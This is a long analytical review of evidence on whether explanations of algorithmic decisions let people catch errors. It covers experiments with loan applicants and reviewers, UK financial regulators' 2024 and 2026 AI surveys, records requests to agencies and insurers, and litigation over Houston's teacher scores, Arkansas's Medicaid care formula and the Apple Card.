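Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested whether people can spot a wrong refusal. They ran the experiment for the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, with 8,860 UK adults. Each participant looked at five invented credit applications and accepted or challenged each decision, earning money for correct answers. The algorithm, a simple decision tree, had correctly approved one applicant and correctly refused another. It had wrongly refused the other three:

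- one because of a debt collection account that, according to the applicant's profile, did not exist;
- one because of a debt collection account alone, ignoring an income of £180,000;
- one because it left out relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

Some participants saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants. Others saw the features the algorithm had used, with the importance of each and the direction of its effect. The remaining participants saw both, with or without the exact rule behind the decision. The table gives the results for the data list and, for the other explanations, the difference from those results in percentage points.

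| | Data list | Features used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Noticed the wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Noticed the reliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Noticed the missing features | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Nearly everyone noticed the incorrect data, whichever explanation they saw. This supports the simple remedy of showing applicants the data and asking whether it is correct. But people who learned how the algorithm worked were worse at noticing its flaws, and more confident in their ability to notice them.

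They had learned something about the algorithm, because they were 16 to 18 points better at naming its most important feature. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule is sensible. The experiment was not designed to test that idea. Every group also received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show that explaining the algorithm is worse than not explaining it.

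An explanation can also make people less critical of a decision that is plainly wrong. In *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, John-Mathews (2021) asked 800 people to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan. In half of the scenarios, the algorithm used the applicant's sex and would have approved her if she had been a man. Among people who read about this sexist refusal, 55% made a critical comment when they saw no explanation, 55% when they saw Shapley values, and 38% when they saw counterfactuals about the loan's size and length. The share who wanted to contest the refusal fell from 58% to 37% with counterfactuals, although John-Mathews does not count that drop as statistically significant.

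The counterfactuals covered only features an applicant can change, which excluded sex, so the result may reflect that omission more than the effect of counterfactuals in general. John-Mathews worries that companies choose explanations by testing how customers react. A bank that did this with the explanations in this study would pick the one that drew the fewest complaints about discrimination.

A reason that explains nothing can still make a decision seem fairer. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany official decisions about a day-care place, a university application and an asylum seeker's request to move. Some letters gave only the outcome, while others added that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations", which should be true of every official decision. When the decision was automated, this sentence raised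 perceived fairness by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Reasons about the individual case raised it by 1.1 to 1.2 points and more than halved the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions, although participants had no means of checking whether those reasons were true.

People do react to an explanation that admits something bad. In a hiring experiment in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants rated a decision as less fair when the explanation was openly discriminatory than when they got no explanation. According to the paper, an employer would avoid writing such an explanation for fear of prosecution. The style of an explanation seems to matter less. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, found that it affected people's sense of justice mainly when they saw several styles, and a refused applicant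 normally sees only one.

### Staff who review a model's output

A reviewer, unlike the applicant, sees many cases and can learn what the model's mistakes look like. Two studies from 2021 cast doubt on whether explanations help her catch them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that giving people more information about a model can make its mistakes harder to detect. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

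Later work has mostly agreed. Schemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled earlier experiments and found that explanations based on features or rules often did not improve decisions more than the prediction alone did. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that explanations written by language models appeared to make people rely on the predictions more without making their decisions meaningfully more accurate. When the explanations were persuasive, fewer participants were more accurate than the model, and decision times were longer and less predictable.

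Explanations also do not reliably produce trust. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, reports a weak correlation of 0.194 between the two, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. A reviewer who trusts a model more does not necessarily judge it more accurately.

Many of the studies of professionals come from medicine. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians followed a model's advice on hospital admissions 86% of the time on average, sometimes when it was wrong. The more experienced clinicians followed it more often, so experience may offer little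 protection against wrong advice. But the cases the model got wrong were also harder for people to judge, which may explain some of the agreement.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) compared advice on shift plans with and without explanations. Participants welcomed the explanations, but accepted about as many suggestions with them as without, and were no more confident in their decisions. Eye tracking showed that they spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan, and the researchers concluded that reading the explanation had replaced checking. A reviewer at a lender could likewise read a list of SHAP values instead of the applicant's documents, and miss an error that only the documents would show.

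Explanations can also improve average accuracy while making treatment less equal. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) gave participants predictions from biased models. With explanations, participants made more accurate decisions overall, but they accepted fewer female applicants and about as many male applicants as without them. An organisation that measured only accuracy would have seen the improvement but missed the fall in female acceptances.

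### Human review as the safeguard

Many organisations rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes, and the law often requires that person's involvement to be meaningful. For them, average accuracy is the wrong measure. Suppose a lender's model recommends a yes or a no on 100 applications and is wrong about 20 of them. These invented figures show what can happen when explanations make the reviewers agree with it more often:

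| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 60 of 80 | 66 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct final decisions | 70 | 70 |
| Model's mistakes caught | 10 | 4 |

The reviewers make 70 correct decisions with or without explanations, but with explanations they catch 4 of the model's mistakes instead of 10. Whenever people agree with a model more often and their accuracy stays the same, they accept one extra wrong recommendation for every extra correct one.

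In this example the lender would have done better without reviewers, since the model alone was right 80 times. It might still keep them because they can consider evidence the model didn't have, or because the law requires it. But their signatures would not prove that anyone had checked the refusals. Neither would a high rate of agreement with the model, which could mean either that the model is good or that the reviewers are careless. The lender could test the reviewers by adding some applications with known errors to their queue and counting how many they catch.

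### Legal experts

For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) contacted about thirty legal experts on the GDPR, who might be expected to get more out of an explanation than a bank customer would. The researchers received nine valid questionnaires and held six interviews of about half an hour each. The questionnaire asked the experts to imagine being legal consultants at a bank whose model had refused a customer credit.

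Every expert saw a global SHAP chart, which ranks the features across all customers. Each also saw two of three local explanations: SHAP values, counterfactuals from DiCE, and rules from LORE, a program that gives the rule behind the refusal and another that would have led to approval.

Most of the experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information. "But I am a lawyer," one protested in an interview. They thought the global chart was of little use to a customer because it contained nothing about her own case. They were evenly split on whether local SHAP values would help her contest the refusal, but largely agreed that the values would not let her check whether it was lawful and fair. A small majority thought DiCE would help her contest the refusal. One expert said DiCE seemed great for making a customer happy but could not see how it would help anyone assess the risk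 of discrimination, which is close to what John-Mathews found with the sexist refusal. Opinions on LORE ranged from hardly helpful to fairly clear.

The experts gave much the same answers whether the model was right or wrong to class the customer as a high risk. They were judging whether the explanation gave her enough to act on, which she needs in either case. Two interviewees argued strongly for adding a justification, as Górski does.

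State and colleagues call the results on legal compliance mixed and decline to say that any of the methods complies with the GDPR. In their reading, the experts saw an explanation as compliant to the extent that it let people exercise their rights. A bank therefore cannot treat buying a well-known explanation tool as proof that it has met its duty.

The study involved only nine experts, and only four of them assessed LORE. State and colleagues found the experts through their own professional contacts, most of them seem to have been academics, and some of the questions were leading. The scenario also assumed that the bank was telling the truth. The experts' opinions cannot show what lawyers in general think, let alone what a court would decide, and the Court of Justice has itself suggested counterfactuals. But they do make it harder to believe that an ordinary customer would understand the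 same charts.

### Better-designed and interactive explanations

One of the experts called the explanations "a very good intermediate level before the final product", and defenders of the technique can fairly say that most experiments test unfinished products. State and colleagues recommend combining global and local information, putting plain text next to the charts, and letting people open more layers of detail.

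There is evidence that explanations can help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviewed 34 studies that measured clinical decisions, and 23 of them reported better diagnostic performance. But many of these studies compared clinicians before and after they received AI assistance. In one, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when clinicians received both a model's assistance and its explanations, and some or all of that gain could have come from the assistance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) avoids this problem by showing the prediction and the explanation in separate stages. It concludes that the kind of support people need depends on the task.

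Studies that deliberately include wrong advice are more persuasive. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes one in which clinicians with explanations were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. However, the review also lists it among three studies in which reliance on the system was associated with problems such as over-reliance. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, people reading radiology reports sometimes corrected their own wrong answers after seeing the explanation for a wrong prediction. Evidently, a bad explanation can alert readers to a bad prediction if they know enough to recognise that the explanation is bad.

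When an explanation is shown and which parts are highlighted may matter as much as what it says. *From Text to Trust* (2025) cites an experiment that highlighted only the parts of an explanation that matched the user's own reasoning. The highlighting reduced over-reliance, although people also agreed with the model more often. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving supporting explanations when a user's trust is low, because people who constantly see long written explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without examining them. A lender that followed this advice would need a way to measure its reviewers' trust as they worked.

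Letting applicants ask questions is the most promising change. In *Information That Matters* (2024), people received explanations in answer to their own questions, and afterwards only one participant both failed to understand the system and felt that her understanding had dropped sharply. "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it," she said. These findings rest on people's own reports, and Belton and colleagues found that confidence can rise while judgement gets worse. The participant who realized she didn't understand may have learned more than some who thought they did. The proposal to let applicants choose their own counterfactual queries should be tested with some wrong decisions included.

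People also want help from other people. Yurrita and her co-authors interviewed 21 citizens who had rented out their homes. The interviewees asked for help understanding a decision, support in contesting it and clarity about who was responsible. Better wording can provide some of the help with understanding, but the rest of what they asked for requires staff.

### Real refusals

In most of these experiments, nobody had lost a loan or a job. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), participants who were told that an algorithm had failed them rated the process about one point less fair on a seven-point scale. This effect was larger than that of learning that the algorithm's error rates were very biased. It was about as large as the benefit of giving individual reasons in the German experiment, although the two studies asked different questions. A real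 refusal might therefore cancel much of the goodwill that an explanation produces in an experiment, and real applicants may be more suspicious than people who only imagine being refused.

Applicants also remember details of their own lives, such as whether they missed a payment, whereas participants have to compare an invented profile with an invented file. On the other hand, Belton and colleagues warned their participants that the algorithm could make errors, and three of the five decisions were wrong. An applicant sees only one decision, gets no such warning, and may assume that the bank's computer is right.

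Reviewers' working conditions are just as hard to reproduce. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), each participant practised on eight loan requests and then decided eight more. Someone who reviews refusals for a living may see far fewer errors per hundred cases, grow tired and have a manager who wants the queue cleared. These conditions would probably make her less watchful, but experience with real files might help her. Short experiments cannot show which matters more.

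Participants in an experiment can challenge a decision with a click, but a real applicant has to write to the lender, find evidence and wait, perhaps losing the flat she wanted, and the lender may still say no. In the real disputes that Stewart examined, people who had no access to evidence about the algorithm succeeded in only 1 of 11 cases. In six disputes with online platforms, the algorithm came under full scrutiny, but the people still lost on points of legal doctrine. The numbers are small, and Stewart does not claim that access to evidence causes success. But these disputes began after people had suspected an error and decided to fight it, and none of the experiments follow an applicant beyond that point.

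## Surveys of organisations and tests of what they produce when asked

How far an applicant gets with a complaint depends partly on what the organisation knows about its own system. Regulators have asked financial firms how well they understand the systems they use. Researchers have asked agencies and companies for explanations and recorded the responses. The surveys cover more organisations, but they rely on the firms' own answers, which nobody checks.

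### What British financial firms reported in 2026

The most direct figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey on the subject with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that participation was voluntary. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded, and 105 completed the full version. The regulators present the results as evidence about these firms rather than the whole industry.

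Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 24% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of the AI systems they got from other companies, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements.

If these percentages refer to the 105 firms that completed the survey, the 24% that claimed deep knowledge of what they had bought were about 25 firms. Wraight writes that the 81% relied on vendors "instead", but the two figures add up to 105%, so at least 5% of respondents must have given both answers if the same firms answered both questions. A lender could easily do both, for example because its contract lets it test the vendor's model. The 81% therefore includes lenders that have only the vendor's word and lenders that have useful contractual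 rights. Only the first group has no way to answer an applicant who asks about her 0.70.

Few firms seem to treat the gap as a reason not to buy. Limited transparency was a major constraint on adopting third-party AI for 34% of respondents, compared with 40% for security and resilience. Since 76% did not report deep knowledge, at least 42% neither reported deep knowledge nor saw limited transparency as a major constraint, again assuming that the same firms answered both questions.

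They do find the systems hard to govern. The most common governance problem in the survey was applying their usual rules for managing model risk to vendors' models, which 54% found difficult. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms completing the full survey had company-wide AI policies or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. A policy may require a lender to understand its models, but the lender would need regular testing to discover that a vendor's reason codes had stopped matching the model.

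### Which systems these are

Third-party systems made up 39% of all the AI systems that firms reported in 2026 and 53% of those that firms rated as highly material. A third-party system was therefore about 1.8 times as likely as an in-house one to be rated highly material. The same calculation for 2024 gives 1.1, so a system's origin made almost no difference then.

The figures have two weaknesses as evidence about automated decisions. First, they count systems rather than firms, and the ten firms with the most systems accounted for 43% of the total, so a few large institutions can shift the result. Second, materiality measures importance to the firm. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) defined it by factors such as financial exposure, the number of customers affected and the possible effect on the firm's solvency. A model that refuses a few hundred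 small loans a year could rate low, even though it matters greatly to the people refused.

Many of the systems make no decisions about customers. In 2026 about 31% were in operations and IT, and no other area had more than 11%. Firms also remain cautious about AI agents, which can carry out tasks by themselves. No more than 9% of respondents used agents to approve customer outcomes or expected to within a year. This is weak evidence about ordinary scoring models, which lenders used to refuse loans long before AI agents were available.

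In the 2024 report, third-party systems made up 65% of AI uses in human resources, the highest share of any business area and about twice the overall share of 33%. A bank that builds its own credit models may therefore still depend on a vendor to explain why it rejected a job applicant.

### Comparing 2026 with 2024

The regulators asked different questions in their two surveys, so the results don't show that understanding is getting worse. In 2024, 34% of firms said they had "complete understanding" of the AI technologies they used, while in 2026, 24% claimed deep knowledge of third-party systems.

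| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196, of which 105 in full |
| Third-party share of all systems | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | 35% | 53% |
| High-materiality share of all systems | 16% | About 7% |
| What firms described | Their understanding of all their AI technologies together | Their knowledge of third-party and in-house systems separately |
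| Answers | 34% complete, 46% partial | Deep knowledge: 24% third-party, 77% in-house |

In 2024 a firm had to give one answer for all its systems, so a bank that knew its own credit model thoroughly but knew nothing about its vendor's fraud software would probably have chosen "partial". In 2026 the same bank could report deep knowledge of the credit model but not of the fraud software, even if what it knew hadn't changed. "Complete" and "deep" are also different standards. The regulators caution against direct comparisons because the group of firms that answered had changed.

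The 2024 report attributed the partial understanding largely to third-party models. The 2026 answers were consistent with this, showing a gap of 53 percentage points when firms were asked separately about third-party models and their own. This is the strongest survey evidence that buying a system, rather than just using a complicated one, leaves an organisation less able to explain it. The comparison is imperfect because firms may buy the systems that are hardest to build, and those might be harder to understand whoever built them.

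### Firms that have explanation software

In 2024, 81% of the firms using AI used at least one explainability method. (This figure is separate from the 81% who relied on vendors in 2026.) Feature importance, which ranks a model's features overall, was the most common method, at 72%. Shapley values followed at 64%, and more than half of the firms used three or more methods.

Most firms therefore had tools that could produce reasons, but only about a third claimed complete understanding. The published figures on these tools do not separate third-party models from in-house ones, and a firm that receives only a score cannot run SHAP on the model behind it. The figures also do not show how many firms tested the results or used them in letters to customers. A firm that uses SHAP only to find faults during development would count towards the 64%, as would a lender that uses it to explain every refusal.

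Gradient boosting, the family of models that includes XGBoost, accounted for 32% of AI uses in 2024, far more than any other type. In tests by Blattner and colleagues, explanation tools often disagreed about these models. Using three methods is a sensible precaution only if somebody knows what to do when the methods disagree, and most of the practitioners Krishna and colleagues studied had no sound way to choose between them.

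By 2026, generative AI made up 56% of reported systems, according to DIGIT. Firms that learned to explain credit models with Shapley values cannot simply apply the same method to a language model that reads documents and writes its own reasons.

### What the FCA has seen for itself

Supervisors can look inside firms, so their observations partly check what firms report. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports that the FCA talked to about 140 firms during 2025, mainly about cyber threats and new technology, and found it a "challenge" for them to judge whether a supplier's use of AI fitted their own risk frameworks. That judgement is more basic than explaining a refusal, and a lender that can't make it is unlikely to know why a vendor's system gave one applicant 0.70.

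On 19 October 2026, a week before the survey results, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). It drew them from its supervisory work, its contacts with the industry and programmes in which it supports firms testing AI. An article by the law firm Latham & Watkins, republished in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), lists the examples' three main subjects: the treatment of customers, especially vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and operational resilience. The examples show firms how existing rules apply to AI and do not add new ones.

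The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). The survey a week later measured how common reliance is, but not how much of it is excessive. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers warned of tougher supervision after the FCA detected failings at more than 200 firms. That figure covers failings in the use of AI generally, so it does not show how many firms were unable to explain their decisions.

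### Bank executives in other countries

Surveys outside Britain have mostly covered what executives want from AI rather than what they know about it. In June and July 2026 the research company FT Longitude questioned 300 banking executives in 31 countries. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* reports that 63% would consider less transparent AI if it performed better. Only 18% said their banks had fully operational, embedded processes for governing AI models. One in ten said AI at their banks already made autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale, and 76% expected this within five years.

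The software companies SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks, paid for the research, and their interest could have influenced the choice of questions. Banks that are willing to consider a less transparent system also may not buy one. Still, the answer fits the British finding that many firms buy systems they do not know well and do not see this as a major obstacle. If most banks would accept less transparency, vendors have little commercial reason to increase it.

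Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* summarises another global survey, which found that AI had advanced faster than firms and regulators could manage its risks. The regulators worried about cyberattacks, herding (many firms acting alike at once) and concentration. These are mainly dangers to the whole financial system, so they are little help in judging whether a bank could explain an individual refusal.

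### Forty-two requests to American public agencies

For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman filed 42 open-records requests in 23 states to test what public bodies could produce about six predictive programs. These programs assessed, for example, which defendants might commit another crime, which children were at risk of abuse and where the police should patrol. Companies, non-profit bodies and academics had developed them. Brauneis and Goodman wanted enough information to identify the policy choices in each program and judge how useful and fair it was.

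Almost none of the organisations asked provided the information requested. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, could provide both its predictive algorithm and substantial detail about how the developers had produced it. The county commissioned the algorithm from a team of academics and uses it to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. An agency that hires outside experts can evidently still obtain this information if it arranges to do so when commissioning the work.

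Courts used the Public Safety Assessment to score defendants awaiting trial. The foundation that developed it had published the nine factors and their weights, so a defendant could add up the points and check the score. However, the foundation's agreements with some courts barred them from disclosing information about the tool. A defendant could learn exactly how the court had calculated the score but not why a past failure to appear in court counted for as much as it did, and the court might not be able to justify the score.

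Trade secrecy obstructed many requests, but Brauneis and Goodman considered poor record-keeping a bigger obstacle. Agencies often had no suitable records of what they wanted a program to achieve or how they had tested it, and they had not insisted that contractors supply this information. Open-records laws give people access to existing documents and generally do not oblige an agency to write new ones, so an agency that had no records could comply without providing any.

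The requests concerned whole programs, and nobody asked why a particular defendant or family received their score. An agency that failed this test could still have known something about individual cases, such as the threshold it applied. But without records of the model's purpose and testing, it would have struggled to show that any one score was trustworthy. The study is eight years old, and agencies may keep better records today.

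### Requests to 26 European insurers

Jacob Dexe and colleagues came closer to testing individual explanations in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2022). They recruited insurance customers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, who used their GDPR rights to ask 26 insurers how they set premiums. Each insurer was answering its own customer, whose data it held, unlike an agency answering an academic.

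The replies had shortcomings and omissions. One possible reason the researchers considered is that companies read the duty differently, since its wording varies between translations of the GDPR. The English text requires "meaningful" information about the logic involved, and the Dutch text "useful" information. An insurer could also argue that setting a premium is not a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, in which case it would not have to explain the logic.

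An insurance premium is easier to explain than many credit scores. Suppose an insurer starts from a base price of 200, multiplies it by 1.3 because the customer lives in an area with many burglaries and by 0.9 because she has a good lock, and charges her 234. If the insurer told her that it considers "address and security", she would know which data it used. If it sent her the base price and both multipliers, she could see how much her address added to the price and whether the insurer had recorded the lock. The second reply is hardly longer, and it does not require SHAP or any other special method.

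Insurers have traditionally had their own actuaries build such formulas, so a vague reply from an insurer is less likely to mean that nobody in the company knows the answer. But the person who handles data requests may not know it, and may send a standard privacy text without asking the pricing department.

These requests predate the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling in Dun & Bradstreet. Insurers could then defend a general answer more easily, and the same 26 might reply more fully today. Volunteers could cheaply repeat the requests to see whether the ruling has changed what customers receive.

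### What 391 employers published

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain automated tools in hiring to publish the results of an independent bias audit and notify candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. If an employer's website shows no audit, a visitor cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, believes that its recruiters make the real decisions, or is ignoring the law. The researchers chose their title because of this ambiguity.

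Even if an audit were published, a rejected candidate could not learn from it why the tool ranked her 40th. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, which might give her grounds for suspicion. The employer can also commission the audit without learning the reason for her rank, because the auditor needs the tool's results and not its formula.

### Whether firms overstate their understanding

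The claim of "complete understanding" in 2024 is hard to take literally, because gradient boosting models may combine hundreds of decision trees, and even the people who build large language models cannot trace how the models reach most of their answers. The 34% of firms that chose this answer probably meant that they knew what their systems were for, what data they used and how well they performed. A firm could know all of this and still be unable to say why one applicant was refused.

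Firms also had a reason to look competent, since their regulators were asking the questions. Because the survey was voluntary, firms that understood little about what their systems do may have been less inclined to take part. Both effects would make the industry's understanding look better than it is.

However, only about a quarter of respondents in 2026 claimed deep knowledge of third-party systems, even though admitting to a regulator that they lack it is damaging. The regulators publish only anonymous totals, at least in the 2024 report, which makes candour less risky. Exaggeration is more plausible in the 77% figure for in-house systems, because a firm has no vendor to blame for not knowing its own model. The low figure for third-party systems is therefore more believable, and if it is wrong, it is more likely to be too high than too low.

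A regulator could test a firm that claims deep knowledge of its model by choosing one refused applicant from its files. The regulator could ask which reference applicants the firm used to produce her listed reasons, then have it correct one entry in her file and rerun the model. A firm whose engineers understand the formula perfectly might fail because nobody kept the version that scored her, yet the surveys would have ranked it above a firm that might pass with modest knowledge of the formula but good access to the model.

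### Ignorance or reluctance

A poor reply to an applicant could mean that the organisation does not know the answer or that it does not want to give it. SCHUFA's letters of 2023 clearly show reluctance, because the bureau had calculated the scores itself. The banks that used the scores mostly did not know how they were calculated.

What the organisation withholds can suggest whether it knows the answer. A lender always knows its own threshold and lending rules, so ignorance cannot explain a refusal to disclose them. If it discloses these but says nothing about how the vendor's model produced the 0.70, ignorance becomes more likely. If a contract forbids disclosure, however, the lender may know the answer and be unable to pass it on. The lender did agree to that contract, perhaps without considering that an applicant might ask.

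The American agencies mostly seem to have lacked the information, because they so often had no records. The insurers are more likely to have been reluctant, read the law narrowly or had poor communication between departments. These inferences rest as much on the kind of organisation as on the replies, and neither study could inspect what the organisations held internally.

Ordering a lender to disclose more will work if it is hiding what it knows. If it does not know how the decision was made, it will send a letter copied from the vendor, and what it needs is a different contract, better records or another model. The applicant cannot tell which kind of lender she is dealing with, but a court or regulator that can demand the internal files can.

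## Court and enforcement records of organisations asked to account for decisions

Judges and regulators can demand documents and question staff, so their records show what an organisation knew as well as what it told the people affected. A Texas school district, an Arkansas state agency, the bank behind the Apple Card and the ride-hailing company Uber have all had to account for their decisions to courts or regulators. The district and the agency depended on outside suppliers, while the bank and Uber ran their own systems.

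### Houston: teacher scores the school district could not check

Between 2011 and 2015 the Houston Independent School District rated its teachers partly on their students' test results. The software company SAS calculated the scores with EVAAS, a statistical model that compares the progress of a teacher's students with the state average. For most of that time, the results made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and in each of three school years between 20% and 25% of them left. The teachers' union and several teachers sued.

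A teacher's rating depended on her score divided by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the score is, and she had no means of checking either number. The district's board counted anyone at −2.00 or below as ineffective. If a teacher's students fell 3 points short of average progress, a standard error of 1.50 would put her at −2.00 and she would count as ineffective, but a standard error of 1.52 would put her at −1.97, above the cutoff.

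The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas wrote in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) that the school district could tell a teacher which students counted towards her score and what share of their teaching was hers, and could describe the method in general terms. It could not show how SAS had calculated her score from the test results, because SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and withheld them from the district too. The district admitted that it did not verify or audit the scores and paid nobody else to do so. It also conceded that a teacher who tried to reproduce her score would fail. The teachers' expert had failed to do so, despite having far more access to the computer code than any teacher.

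Even a proven mistake in a Houston teacher's score might have gone uncorrected. The district told teachers that correcting one score meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change everyone else's scores. A lender, by contrast, can usually correct one applicant's file and rerun the model for her alone. Houston teachers also needed the data behind all the scores to verify their own.

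On 4 May 2017 the judge, Stephen Smith, refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that this denied them due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the state takes away something such as a job. He relied on a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory no longer had their samples, so they could not have them retested, and an appeal court found the dismissals unfair. Smith agreed that the teachers also needed a chance to test their scores. He wrote that SAS could keep its secrets, but that if secret algorithms were incompatible with due process, the remedy was to overturn the district's policy. The European ruling in the Dun & Bradstreet case instead lets a judge or regulator decide how much of a trade secret the person may see.

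Smith rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were too unreliable to use. The Constitution requires only a rational connection between a public body's method and its aim, and one of the teachers' experts had accepted that EVAAS scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results. Courts had upheld similar systems in Florida and Tennessee. The teachers therefore had a strong claim to check the district's calculations, but almost no claim to make the district justify its choice of measure.

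The case ended in a settlement in October 2017. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that the teachers cannot independently test or challenge. American School & University reported that the district also paid $237,000 in legal fees. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. No court found that any teacher's score was wrong, but the evidence showed that nobody at the district would have known if one had been.

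### Arkansas: a care formula nobody at the agency could explain

In January 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using a formula to set the hours of home care for disabled and frail elderly people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Nurses had previously decided the hours themselves. Under the new system, a nurse asked more than 280 questions, software used the answers to sort the person into one of 23 groups, and everyone in a group got the same number of hours. The formula did not use machine learning. Its rules filled 16 pages, and anyone who applied them correctly to the same answers would assign the person to the same group.

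Several organisations contributed to each decision. InterRAI, a non-profit, designed the tool, as Lecher (2018) reported in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. An outside company put it into software, and the department chose the number of hours for each group.

Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a briefing by the lawyers who challenged the cuts, summarises what came out in court. The head of the responsible division and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the formula, could not explain it and knew of nobody in the department who could. The department also admitted that it had lost the data it had used to set the hours for each group, so it could tell a woman how many hours her group received but could not show her why that number was right.

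It also told the court that it did not regularly count the people who lost hours. A single review in May 2016 found that 47% of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid, said the typical allocation was about five hours a day, down from eight, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

The lawsuits also exposed errors. The Markup (2020) reported that the software vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people. At a federal trial, the founder of the grouping system applied the published rules to a client's case and got a different result from the department's software. The teachers' expert in Houston had been unable to make this kind of check. The formula was interpretable, so the decisions could be checked, but only by someone who understood it, and the department employed nobody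 who did.

The courts dealt mainly with what the department had told people. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, a federal judgment of 1 November 2016, a 90-year-old woman won her claim that the department had not adequately explained in its notice why it was cutting her hours. She lost a separate claim that the department lacked clear enough standards. The department rewrote its notices but kept using the formula.

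Seven other recipients then sued in a state court, arguing that the Arkansas Department of Human Services had not properly told the public about the formula before adopting it. According to the department, the court temporarily barred it in February 2017 from reassessing the seven. In May 2018 the court barred it from using the formula for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. The department passed an emergency rule and kept using the formula. The trial judge held it in contempt for this, but in April 2019 the state's Supreme Court overturned his finding by five votes to two.

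Arkansas could not go back to relying on nurses' discretion. A federal Medicaid official wrote that her agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", so the state needed a standard tool. After 2018, it replaced the formula with a different system that still used algorithms. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the side that fought the original cuts, the new system classified 30% of the people on the programme as entirely ineligible, and many lost their care before they could appeal.

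After three years of litigation, recipients had clearer notices and a different formula, but no court had ruled on how many hours of care any of them needed.

### Apple Card: a bank that could explain its decisions to a regulator

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him a limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. One of Apple's co-founders reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Many people concluded that the algorithm discriminated against women.

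Goldman Sachs set the credit policy for the Apple Card, ran the underwriting model and handled customer service, although Apple advertised the card as "created by Apple, not a bank". Goldman used credit reports from the bureau TransUnion along with other data. Because it controlled the model and the lending rules, it was in a much stronger position to account for its decisions than the Houston school district.

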